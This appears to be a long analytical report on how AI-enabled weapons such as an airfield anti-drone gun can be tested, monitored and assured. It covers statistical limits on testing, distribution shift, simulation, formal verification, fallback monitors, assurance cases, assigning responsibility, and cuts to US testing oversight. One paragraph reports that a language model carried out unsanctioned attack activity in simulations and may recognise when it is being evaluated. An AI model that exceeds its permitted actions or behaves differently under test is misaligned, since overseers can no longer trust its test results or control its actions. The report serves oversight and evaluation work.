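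Pairwise testing can miss any fault that needs three or more conditions at once. Twelve conditions with two possible values each have 1,760 possible combinations of three values. Each configuration contains 220 of these combinations, so a test of seven configurations covers at most 1,540 and misses at least 220. LogiGear Magazine describes a fault in a medical device that appeared only when four conditions coincided, one of which was that 31 days had passed. The loss of the British Tornado in 2003 also required several conditions to coincide.

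*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, suggests running tests that cover all combinations of four to six conditions, but acknowledges that even this does not guarantee finding every defect. The advice suits conventional programs, where a combination usually either triggers a fault or doesn't, so one test of each is enough. A detector that has learned from examples may succeed 1,999 times in one configuration and fail the next time, because its result also depends on thousands of pixel values that nobody listed as conditions. The published failure counts may also make the remaining faults look simpler than they are. Kuhn (2012) asked whether the faults that survive testing and repair involve more conditions than those already found.

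### Butler and Finelli's argument

Aviation engineers met this problem early because they aim for extremely low failure rates. In 1993 NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish such rates. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If its failure rate is constant, its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours, so a tester with one unit could expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a firm estimate.

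Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid the wait. One is to track how the failure rate falls as developers remove faults, and extrapolate. In one experiment, the rate was below one failure per 1,000 inputs after programmers had removed six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot rule out rare joint failures either. If one occurs every 10 million hours on average,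 a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

Few people would demand a failure rate of one in a billion from an anti-drone gun. A gun that wrongly attacked one harmless aircraft in 100,000 would do so about once in 30,000 hours of operation, assuming twelve-hour nights. Butler and Finelli call that range moderate reliability and think experiments can still measure failure rates within it. Their figure of a million years is therefore a poor argument against testing most weapons. It applies more directly to systems where a single failure could bring down an airliner or start a war, because the tolerable failure rate is much lower.

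Other specialists reached similar conclusions about software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

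Slow systems that people can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.32 years of testing could be enough for the one-in-a-billion target. But they point out that someone also has to establish whether each answer was right, so target-nomination software may not qualify. A team can run it on thousands of stored cases overnight, but an analyst may need days to find out whether a man was a fighter, and may never be certain.

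### Trials that are not really separate

The formula holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the gun's errors come from fog, so that it either handles a whole night correctly or makes mistakes throughout. Then 5,990 crossings over 150 nights amount to only 150 trials. If all of them go well, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one night in 50 is bad, which is much weaker than a limit of one error in 2,000 crossings.

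Image collections have the same weakness. Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that radar images of one vehicle taken from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates. If developers split such images at random between training and testing, they test the model on images that are almost the same as those it was trained on. A supplier who reports the number of test images should therefore also report how many vehicles, places and days they came from.

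### Conditions outside the test

Developers usually score a learned model on examples held back from its training data. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain that using this score to predict performance assumes that future inputs will resemble the training data. A model also gives answers for inputs far from anything in that data, even though it has little basis for those answers.

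Shaya measured how much this can matter in synthetic aperture radar, which produces images of the ground in any weather, by day or night. A network was trained to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple landscapes, and correctly identified the vehicle in 96.8 percent of images held back from training. On images from three more cluttered landscapes, its accuracy fell to 22.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing.

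Shaya then trained networks on images with the vehicles blanked out. These networks still identified 75.6 percent of the missing vehicles in the familiar landscapes, but only 6.9 percent in the new ones. Networks given only the vehicle reached 30.8 percent in the new landscapes, more than those given the whole image. The background had helped in the familiar landscapes but misled the networks in the new ones, as snow had misled the husky classifier. Adding test images from the familiar landscapes would have made the 96.8 percent estimate more precise without revealing the problem.

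Accuracy also depended heavily on the angle of view. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57 percent when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, 39 percent when it differed by 30 degrees and 26 percent when it differed by 45. The angle could change in this way if a drone had to fly higher than planned.

Gaps in the training data for particular vehicles lowered accuracy further. In one experiment, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had none within 45 degrees of it. The network correctly identified only 9 percent of the images of those ten types and misidentified 89.5 percent as one of the other 30. A military system with similar gaps in its training data could misidentify an ambulance as a troop carrier it was trained to recognize.

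These results come from a single-author preprint on civilian vehicles, and moving from simple to cluttered landscapes is a severe test, so they do not estimate any weapon's error rate. But the official results for the same change of landscape are also low, between 12.9 and 33.6 percent for networks that use comparable images. A ministry could reasonably ask a supplier for both of Shaya's checks, one with the vehicle blanked out and one with the background blanked out, since each needs only one extra training run.

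Camera-based detectors have similar difficulties. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors trained on civilian images. The test footage showed people, civilian cars and armoured vehicles at military sites in France and Norway. The best detector had an average precision of 29.3 percent, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The researchers had no detector trained on military images for comparison, so they could not measure how much performance was lost by training on civilian ones. Some scores were also low because a detector found a tank but left its gun barrel out of the outline.

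Performance on one set of aerial images may not carry over to another either. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports sharp drops in performance between collections. It attributes part of the problem to models that learned from ground-level photographs and rely on features, such as car wheels, that aren't visible from directly above.

A system may give no sign that it has left familiar conditions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that detectors could remain highly confident in wrong answers when the radar echoes from the sea surface changed. Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs might help, but *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) found that one such method was a poor predictor of where a radar classifier would fail. In one set of images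 that the classifier handled well, the method flagged most as unfamiliar.

### Enemies, updates and connected systems

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists jamming and deliberately altered inputs, along with noise and partly hidden targets, among the things a recognition system must withstand. An enemy, unlike noise, looks for the inputs that cause errors. If one situation in 2,000 causes the gun to make an error, random testing can establish that such situations are rare. But an enemy who discovers one can recreate it every night, which makes the average error rate a poor predictor of how often the gun will fail.

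An enemy can deceive a weapon even when it follows its rules perfectly. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which predictably attack the strongest radio source, military or civilian. That predictability helps an enemy who wants to divert them. A ministry can hire specialists to try to deceive a weapon, and should fix any weaknesses they find. But if they find none in a month, the ministry can't calculate an error rate from that, because nobody can draw a random sample of the tricks an enemy might invent.

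If a supplier issues twelve updates a year and each needs 5,990 fresh crossings, the airfield would need almost five years of nights to test them. A tester can save time where an engineer can show that a change affects only, say, the colour of the display. That is hard to show for a retrained detector, and testing only the intended improvement can miss losses elsewhere. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained one of their detectors on civilian drone footage, its score on images from the air rose from 17.5 to 27.1 percent, but its score on images from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9 percent.

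Systems that each pass their own tests may fail together. Suppose the airfield installs a jammer that disrupts hostile drones but also blocks the identification signals of friendly aircraft. Both the jammer and the gun work as intended, but the gun now treats friendly aircraft as targets because it doesn't receive their signals. A tester would find this only by running the two together. Ten connected systems form 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more, not counting variations in weather or software.

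Software agents can also create interactions that no tester planned. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside evidence that the model may recognise when it is being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are not a reliable guide to its behaviour in use, however many trials are run.

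### The crew as part of the test

A weapon's reliability also depends on who uses it. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* compares a novice firing a rifle in a laboratory with a trained marine in a sandy desert, who keeps sand out of the mechanism and may get better results despite the conditions. Crews also maintain autonomous weapons, respond to jamming and decide when not to use them. Tests run by the manufacturer's engineers may therefore be of little use in predicting how reliable a weapon will be when operated by a tired crew with two weeks of training.

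A tester needs many crews, as well as many trials, to learn about crews. Six crews that handle 1,000 crossings each are still a sample of six. By the same formula, a tester who wants to claim that fewer than one crew in 20 would fail a given exercise needs 59 randomly chosen crews to all pass it.

A crew also gets few chances in ordinary operation to show whether it can catch the machine's mistakes. At one error in 2,000 crossings, the gun would make about three errors in the whole 150-night trial. Testers can plant errors to get more cases, but a crew that sees an error every hour may be more alert than one that waits weeks for the next. They can partly correct for this by planting some errors rarely and without warning, though the trial must then run much longer.

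### Comparing the machine with soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that no army has proved its soldiers reliable either. Nobody requires an air-defence crew to identify 300,000 aircraft without a mistake before it goes on duty. Demanding proof only from machines would be a double standard, and it could lead to more civilian deaths if the machines made fewer errors than the people they would replace.

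This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show that a particular machine is better. That requires a measured comparison. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that the comparison should be between people using the autonomous weapon and people doing the same job with conventional ones, but it gives no measured error rates for either group. A fair trial would give both groups the same missions, time pressure and access to outside information. It would count the real threats they missed as well as the harmless objects they attacked, because otherwise the more cautious group would look better simply for firing less.

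The trial should also test people in unfamiliar conditions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measured how well people recognised distorted images and found that their accuracy differed significantly from normal in 58 of 65 conditions. Only four people took part in each condition, so the individual results are rough, but they can be used to compare people and machines on images whose difficulty for people is known. Shaya's 22.8 percent would be easier to interpret alongside a trained analyst's score on the same images.

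Both error rates must refer to the same unit. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection system that is wrong on 5 percent of images but needs 30 images per item. If the errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake on 78.5 percent of items. A supplier who compares the software's error rate per image with a soldier's error rate per target would make the software look much better than it is.

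Such comparisons can also require more trials than a test of the machine alone. Suppose crews without the gun wrongly attack one harmless aircraft in 1,000, and crews with it one in 2,000. A tester would need about 47,000 crossings in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At forty crossings a night, each group would take more than three years, so testers would have to rely on many sites or on simulation.

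Soldiers and autonomous guns with the same average error rate can also cause different patterns of harm. Soldiers vary in training, eyesight and judgement, so many of their mistakes will differ, but a thousand guns running the same software may all misidentify the same new model of air ambulance. If that model enters service across a country in one week, the guns could make a year's expected number of mistakes before anyone finds the cause.

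## Building a case that the system will behave as intended

Live trials cannot feasibly cover every configuration in which a weapon may have to work, so engineers add other kinds of evidence. They test parts separately, simulate rare conditions and prove some properties mathematically. They also install devices that stop the weapon when conditions change. They then have to show that the evidence and safeguards together support a decision to use the weapon.

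### The operating envelope

The case starts with the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions for which there is evidence that the system works as intended. For the airfield gun, the envelope might be visibility above 2 kilometres, wind below 40 kilometres an hour, one software version, a working link to the control tower and a crew that has finished a four-week course. The crew is included because reliability depends on it as well as on the weather. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* notes that a sandstorm can make a reliable weapon unreliable within an hour, so someone has to check the conditions during the night as well as at dusk.

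The envelope should record the combinations of conditions that testers tried, because a list of separate limits can include combinations that nobody has tested. For example, if testers tried the gun in strong wind with the old software and in calm weather with the new, the list would include both strong wind and the new software, even though nobody had tried them together.

The case should also state what the gun does when it leaves its expected performance envelope. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, has testers measure how well users can predict a system's actions, including after the system has left that envelope.

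### From the model to the crew

Testers can begin with the learned model by itself. The manual separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on one, tune it on another and share a third with the government's testers. The testers keep a fourth, independent set, which shares no examples with the others and includes conditions unlike those in training. Developers never see this set, so they cannot tune the model to it. This protection weakens as testing continues, because developers learn something about the hidden cases each time testers explain a failure. Under the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which helps preserve the protection.

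A model that passes its tests on its own may still fail once it is installed in a weapon. Engineers often compress a model to fit the small computer inside a gun or missile, and compression can change the model's outputs. Training a model twice on the same data can also produce two different models, so test results for one do not automatically apply to the other. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, a detector that finds 98 percent of drones in single images may lose track of a drone that passes behind a hangar.

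The next step is to test the complete system with the people who will use it. In *A Socio‑Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life‑Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues describe a base in a city where attackers drive cars full of explosives at the gate. The commander installs rapid-fire guns, and a guard orders them to fire at vehicles he judges hostile. The area in front of the gate is so cramped that the guns may hit bystanders. The guard may also pick the wrong car, which no test of the guns' accuracy would reveal. Heijnen and colleagues would validate the trained people and the software as one system, and do so again when either changes.

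Government testers need the supplier's help for much of this. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods from AI research do not suit the Pentagon, because developers and government testers belong to separate organisations. For example, testers cannot examine a model's internal calculations if the supplier gives them no access to those calculations. The manual therefore tells test organisations to help write purchase contracts, so that they obtain the training data, the trained models and a description of how the developer trained them.

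### Simulation

Simulation is often the only practical way to test a system in rare or dangerous conditions, such as forty drones arriving at once or a damaged airliner crossing the airfield without a working transmitter. The Pentagon combines real equipment, simulated equipment with real operators, and forces that exist only in software. At the airfield, a real crew could operate the real console while a computer simulated the raid.

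Testers have to show that the simulation resembles reality, and the most convincing way is to write down its predictions before a live trial. Suppose the simulation predicts that the gun will destroy 90 percent of drones in rain, but the gun destroys only 12 in 20 live trials. If the prediction were right, a result that bad would occur in about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 trials, so the simulation is almost certainly wrong about rain.

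A live test that agrees with the simulation is weaker evidence than one that disagrees. If the gun destroyed 18 of the 20 drones, exactly as predicted, its true success rate could still be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Twenty trials are also too few to check a claim about errors that occur once in 2,000 crossings. Engineers can compare the simulation with live results on common events, such as the distance at which the radar first detects a drone. They then have to argue that a simulation that is accurate for common events is also accurate for rare errors, which may be false if those errors depend on details the simulation leaves out.

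Live trials to check a simulation against can be scarce. In 2025 the US Navy tested a new long-range missile that homes in on radars, the AARGM-ER, three times against simulated air defences. One test succeeded, according to FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports*, and range safety staff destroyed the missile in flight in another. Most test sites also cannot accommodate the missile's range. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1 to 90 percent, so those trials could hardly show whether a simulation of the missile was accurate.

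### Proving properties mathematically

Formal verification can cover every input in a defined set, which testing cannot do. An engineer gives a tool the software, a set of inputs and a property the output should have. The tool returns a proof that the property holds for the whole set, an input for which the property fails, or no answer because it ran out of time.

For an image classifier, the usual property is that small changes do not alter the label. If x is an image with pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on, and ε is a small tolerance, the tool tries to prove:

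for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, label(x′) = label(x)

Most tools track the range of values that each part of a network can take. Suppose one unit computes max(0, a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. If the gun can fire only when that output exceeds 0.6, no input in the set can make it fire.

In a large network, the calculated ranges widen with each layer until they exclude almost nothing. The tool then has to split the problem into cases by whether each unit is on (positive) or off (zero). A network of 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, although good tools can rule out most of them in large groups.

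In 2017, researchers led by Guy Katz used their tool, Reluplex, to check 45 networks for a drone collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. The researchers proved some properties of the networks and found counterexamples to others. The networks suited the method because each input had a physical meaning, so an engineer could write down what the system should do when, for example, the other aircraft was far away and slow.

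Tools have improved a great deal since then. An international competition has compared them every year since 2020, and its problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These problems are easier than the classifier's size suggests, because they concern variations of particular photographs, and the easiest let only one pixel change. A proof that the gun's detector gives the right label for every slight variation of one helicopter photograph does not cover a photograph of the same helicopter from below. A commander most wants proof that the detector will recognize any air ambulance, but engineers cannot state that property because nobody can write a mathematical definition of "air ambulance" that covers every image of one.

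Ordinary code is easier to verify. An engineer could prove that the gun's trigger software never releases a shot at an object whose measured distance exceeds 3 kilometres, whatever the learned detector proposes. But the proof covers only the measured distance, so if the radar reads 200 metres short, the gun can fire at an aircraft 3.2 kilometres away without breaking the rule. Someone has to measure the radar's error and set the software's limit far enough below 3 kilometres to allow for it. Likewise, a proof about a network does not apply to the compressed version installed on the weapon.

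### Monitors and fallbacks

If engineers cannot prove that complex software is safe, they can have simpler software override it. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, Simplex, in the 1990s. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers understand thoroughly, and a monitor that switches from the complex controller to the simple one. The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still keep the system safe.

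Suppose the airfield gun must never fire towards the control tower. Its barrel turns at up to 100 degrees a second, and the gun takes a tenth of a second to stop firing after the monitor cuts the trigger. The barrel can turn 10 degrees in that time, so the monitor has to cut the trigger at least 10 degrees before the barrel points at the tower. Engineers can calculate this margin from the speed and the delay, without knowing anything about the learned software that aims the gun.

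The design depends on the monitor recognising the danger in time. A barrel's angle is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether an approaching aircraft is unlike anything in the training data. Devices that flag unfamiliar inputs can miss some of them and can also flag familiar ones.

In a hypothetical period of 100 nights, five are foggy and there are 40 harmless crossings a night. The gun wrongly attacks one aircraft in 50 in fog and one in 2,000 otherwise, for an average of 5.9 wrong attacks over the whole period. A monitor that shuts the gun down on four of the foggy nights, and by mistake on two clear ones, reduces that average to about 2.7. The one foggy night it misses accounts for 30 percent of the remaining errors. The shutdowns also leave the airfield without the gun on six nights, and an enemy who notices the pattern will attack in fog.

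That last problem arises because Simplex also assumes that a safe fallback exists. American F-16 fighters carry a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes over from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. It works well because altitude is measurable and climbing is nearly always safe. The gun has no fallback that is nearly always safe. Holding fire protects passing aircraft but exposes the people on the ground to a raid. Handing control to the operator works only if he has the time and information to decide, and he may have neither when a drone crosses the last kilometre in 33 seconds. An enemy who can set off the monitor, for instance by jamming a sensor, can use it to disarm the gun.

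### Watching the system and testing it again

Conditions in service come to differ from those in the trials, so the manual calls on testers to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage a system, and ways to return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. It also calls for timely detection of data drift, a change in the inputs a system receives.

A unit can often detect drift before anyone is hurt. The airfield gun could log the proportion of harmless aircraft that cross without an identification signal. If that proportion rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, perhaps because a delivery company has bought cheaper transmitters, the old error rate no longer applies, even if the gun has not yet made a mistake. Going back to an earlier software version would not help, because the traffic has changed.

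The programme manager must decide in advance which changes will require further tests. New sensors, data feeds and threats are obvious ones. For software updates, engineers usually keep a library of stored cases, including every past failure, and test each new version on it overnight. This catches faults that return but is less effective at catching new ones, especially if the developers know the stored cases. An update to the detector therefore also needs fresh cases and some live crossings with a crew.

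### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a general claim into narrower ones and explains why each piece of evidence supports its claim. A short case for the gun might begin with the claim that the gun is acceptable for defending this airfield at night for the next six months.

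| Narrower claim | Why the evidence would support it | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gun fires only at objects within 3 kilometres | The software blocks shots beyond a measured 2.95 kilometres, and the radar's error is below 50 metres | Proof of the trigger code; 200 measurements of drones at known positions | Supported |
| On clear nights, it wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 2,000 harmless aircraft | The aircraft in the trials resemble local traffic | 5,990 crossings without a wrong attack | Supported, unless errors cluster |
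| It is equally accurate in fog | The simulation reproduces what fog does to the sensors | 6,000 simulated crossings; 80 live crossings on two foggy nights, all without a wrong attack | Not supported |
| The operator stops at least 40 percent of wrong attacks | Planted false alarms resemble real errors | Operators caught 36 of 60 | Supported for crews as alert as those in the exercise |

The trials don't support the claim about fog, even though none went wrong. Eighty crossings can rule out only an error rate above about one in 27, which is far from one in 2,000, and both nights may have had the same kind of fog. The simulated crossings would fill the gap only if someone had checked the simulation against much more real fog.

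The programme should therefore withdraw the claim and remove fog from the envelope. The gun would shut down when visibility fell below 2 kilometres, which an ordinary weather sensor can measure, and the airfield would need another defence on those nights. The opening claim would also have to change from "at night" to "on clear nights". If the commander cannot accept the gap, he can pay for more trials in fog, or someone with the authority can accept the risk for a limited time. Rewording the claim to say that the gun "performs well in most weather" would make the table look better but would not reduce the risk to passing aircraft.

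The format makes such a gap visible, but it also encourages people to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared and checked the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. A reviewer can guard against this by looking for ways each claim could be false. For the gun, the reviewer might ask what happens when an ambulance drone's transmitter fails, which none of the claims in the table addresses.

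### American guidance

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reported that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended putting a senior leader in charge of testing them. The Pentagon has since written much of the missing guidance. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the manuals set out what programmes must do and the guidebooks explain how to do it. Manual 5000.101 took effect in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development, followed in February 2025, and a companion volume on autonomous systems is dated September 2025.

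As issued, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a vehicle detector but not the language model that lets Maven's users ask questions. This is a large gap, and Congress may close part of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a new team that must develop standards and test procedures for AI models across the department. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives a 2028 deadline for assessing major AI systems. The Pentagon was already using language models in Maven in 2026, so they may be in service for two years before the assessment is due.

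### Independent testers and the cuts of 2025

A supplier wants to sell its weapon and programme officers want to deliver it on time, so neither gains much from finding a serious fault late. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 for this reason, after failures that included the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The armed services carry out the tests, and the office oversees them and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* points out that operational tests examine whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specification.

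On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end its contractor support. He called some of its work redundant and projected savings of $300 million a year. Accounts of its earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the congressional watchdog, lists posts by area that total 89 before the cut, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. On these figures, the office had still lost roughly half to two thirds of its posts by January 2026.

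The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Its staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in areas they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor's work managing the data had stopped. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests the law requires. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the audit identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

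The argument for moving faster is serious. Hegseth said in November 2025 that he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", and an airfield that waits 150 nights for a complete trial has no gun in the meantime. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken second opinions without affecting safety, since the services still run tests. But a commander can accept a risk sensibly only after being told how large it is. A programme in a hurry could first field the gun under narrow conditions, such as on clear nights with an operator approving each shot, and widen them as evidence comes in. Troops would get some use of the gun early, but testers would have more work after delivery, when a small office has the least time to spare.

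Secrecy has also increased. The office still criticised weapons by name in its report covering 2025, including the Navy's new jammer, which it judged unreliable and unsuitable for operations. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026). According to the letter, the law requires an unclassified version with no limits on distribution. The Pentagon justified the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified findings and map American weaknesses, Lebanon24 reported, citing the magazine Responsible Statecraft.

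The concern is reasonable for some details. An enemy who reads that the gun fails in fog knows when to attack. A public report could leave out the weakness and still state how many trials were held, whether soldiers or the manufacturer's engineers operated the gun, and whether the testers considered the trials adequate. Without that information, legislators outside the defence committees, allied buyers and independent researchers must rely mostly on the manufacturer's account. Secrecy can also hamper the testers. GAO found that having fewer secure rooms made it harder for the office's staff to oversee classified work.

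Congress's defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but according to the letter, he has not complied. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee in January. Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced them.

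### British practice

Britain relies more on the written safety case. Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence applies to its suppliers, requires a safety case for a given application in a given environment, so the safety claim includes the operating envelope from the start. An AI-enabled weapon needs a safety case in addition to the assessments under JSP 936. The project team is responsible for the case, and an independent auditor may examine it. After the Nimrod review, the ministry created a separate regulator for military aviation, which is now part of the Defence Safety Authority and is outside the project teams' chain of command. The private company QinetiQ runs many of Britain's test ranges under a long-term contract.

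Unlike the United States, Britain has no office with a statutory duty to report test results to the legislature. Warnings from trials can therefore stay inside the ministry, as they did with Ajax, an armoured vehicle unrelated to AI. Trials showed that its noise and vibration could injure crews. A ministry review published in December 2021 found that officials had not acted on early warnings, and soldiers went on testing the vehicle.

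## Naming who is responsible before the system is used

A warning from a trial helps only if somebody is responsible for acting on it. Armed forces often say that whoever holds command authority is responsible for any military action, whether people, machines or both carried it out. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* considers the decision to launch a weapon alongside all the decisions that led up to it. The airfield commander, for example, did not choose the images used to train the gun's drone detector, and he has probably never seen them. If he is the only person named, nobody asks who is responsible for those images until after an accident, when everyone who handled them has a reason to blame someone else.

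A programme can avoid this by listing the decisions that shape what the system attacks and making one named person accountable for each before the system enters service. A court would decide separately, and on other grounds, whether that person had committed a crime.

### The test for a valid assignment

A programme can easily assign a duty to someone who cannot perform it. An assignment is valid only if the person knows of the duty and has the information, time and means to carry it out, as well as the authority to refuse or stop. If any of these is missing, the programme must supply it or give the duty to somebody else.

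Most of this test can be built from research on human control. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the UK's defence laboratory, Boardman and McNeish set out six dimensions of control that a NATO team developed. Users need the authority to choose freely among the available actions, time to decide, and functions that change what the system does. They also need to understand the situation, understand the system and predict how it will behave. None of the six requires users to know that they will have to answer for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition comes close to requiring this, and a programme can meet the requirement by having each person sign for the duty.

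Boardman and McNeish treat control as a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. Their draft requirements use phrases such as "sufficient time" for a trained person to understand the situation and act, and leave each project to fill in the numbers. At the airfield, the operator needs 40 seconds to phone the control tower, so the requirement must allow at least that plus a few seconds to read the screen and press the stop button. A tester can then measure whether the gun meets the requirement.

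The table applies the test to the gun.

| Decision | Who answers for it | What the person must know and be able to do | What would make the assignment invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | The ministry's programme manager, who approves the supplier's design | Know which harmless aircraft fit the profile; be able to reject it | The supplier keeps the profile secret |
| Training data | The supplier's chief engineer | Know which aircraft, weather and viewing angles are missing; be able to delay a release | Managers release the software before she has seen the data |
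| Integration with the base radar | The lead integrator | Know the delays and errors in what the radar sends; be able to keep the gun disconnected | Her contract ends on delivery, and later changes go ahead without her |
| Test claims | The head of the test team | See every result, including failed runs; be able to reject a claim | The team receives only the supplier's summary |
| Legal review | The military lawyer who signs it | Know the intended use, target profile and error rates; be able to refuse or set conditions | Nobody tells the lawyer about later updates |
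| Limits for tonight | The airfield commander | Know the operating envelope and the expected flights; be able to shrink the area or do without the gun | Headquarters has ordered the full area every night |
| Switching the gun on | The duty officer | Know the weather, software version and settings; be able to leave it off | Standing orders say the gun goes on at dusk whatever the weather |
| Supervision | The operator on shift | See what the gun is about to attack and reach the tower; be able to stop it at once | Aircraft arrive faster than the operator can check them |

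An official is responsible for the target profile because it determines which aircraft are at risk, and a supplier has no public mandate to decide that. The supplier's engineer is responsible for the training data because nobody in the ministry knows it as well. But she works for a private company, so the ministry can question her after an accident only if its contract allows it.

The duty assigned to the operator depends on the area the commander chooses. If the commander shrinks the area to 1 kilometre, the operator has 33 seconds instead of 100 and can no longer phone the tower about each aircraft. He can still be given a narrower duty, such as stopping the gun when the tower rings to announce an unexpected flight. The commander, who knew about the 33 seconds when he chose the area, is then responsible for the aircraft that nobody had time to check.

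A valid assignment can also become invalid without anyone changing it. Suppose the airfield buys two more guns and gives all three to the same operator. If three aircraft arrive together, he needs 120 seconds for phone calls but has only 100. Each gun still meets its requirement when tested alone. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can lose control over a combination of systems while appearing to keep it over each one.

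### Decisions with no owner, and decisions with several

Decisions that fall between two organisations are the most likely to have no owner. Suppose the base radar reports a new aircraft immediately but takes four seconds to add its identification signal, and the gun waits only three seconds for that signal before it treats the aircraft as silent. Both products meet their specifications, but for one second every friendly aircraft near the runway looks like a target. Nobody checked the timing, because the supplier and the airfield each assumed the other would do it.

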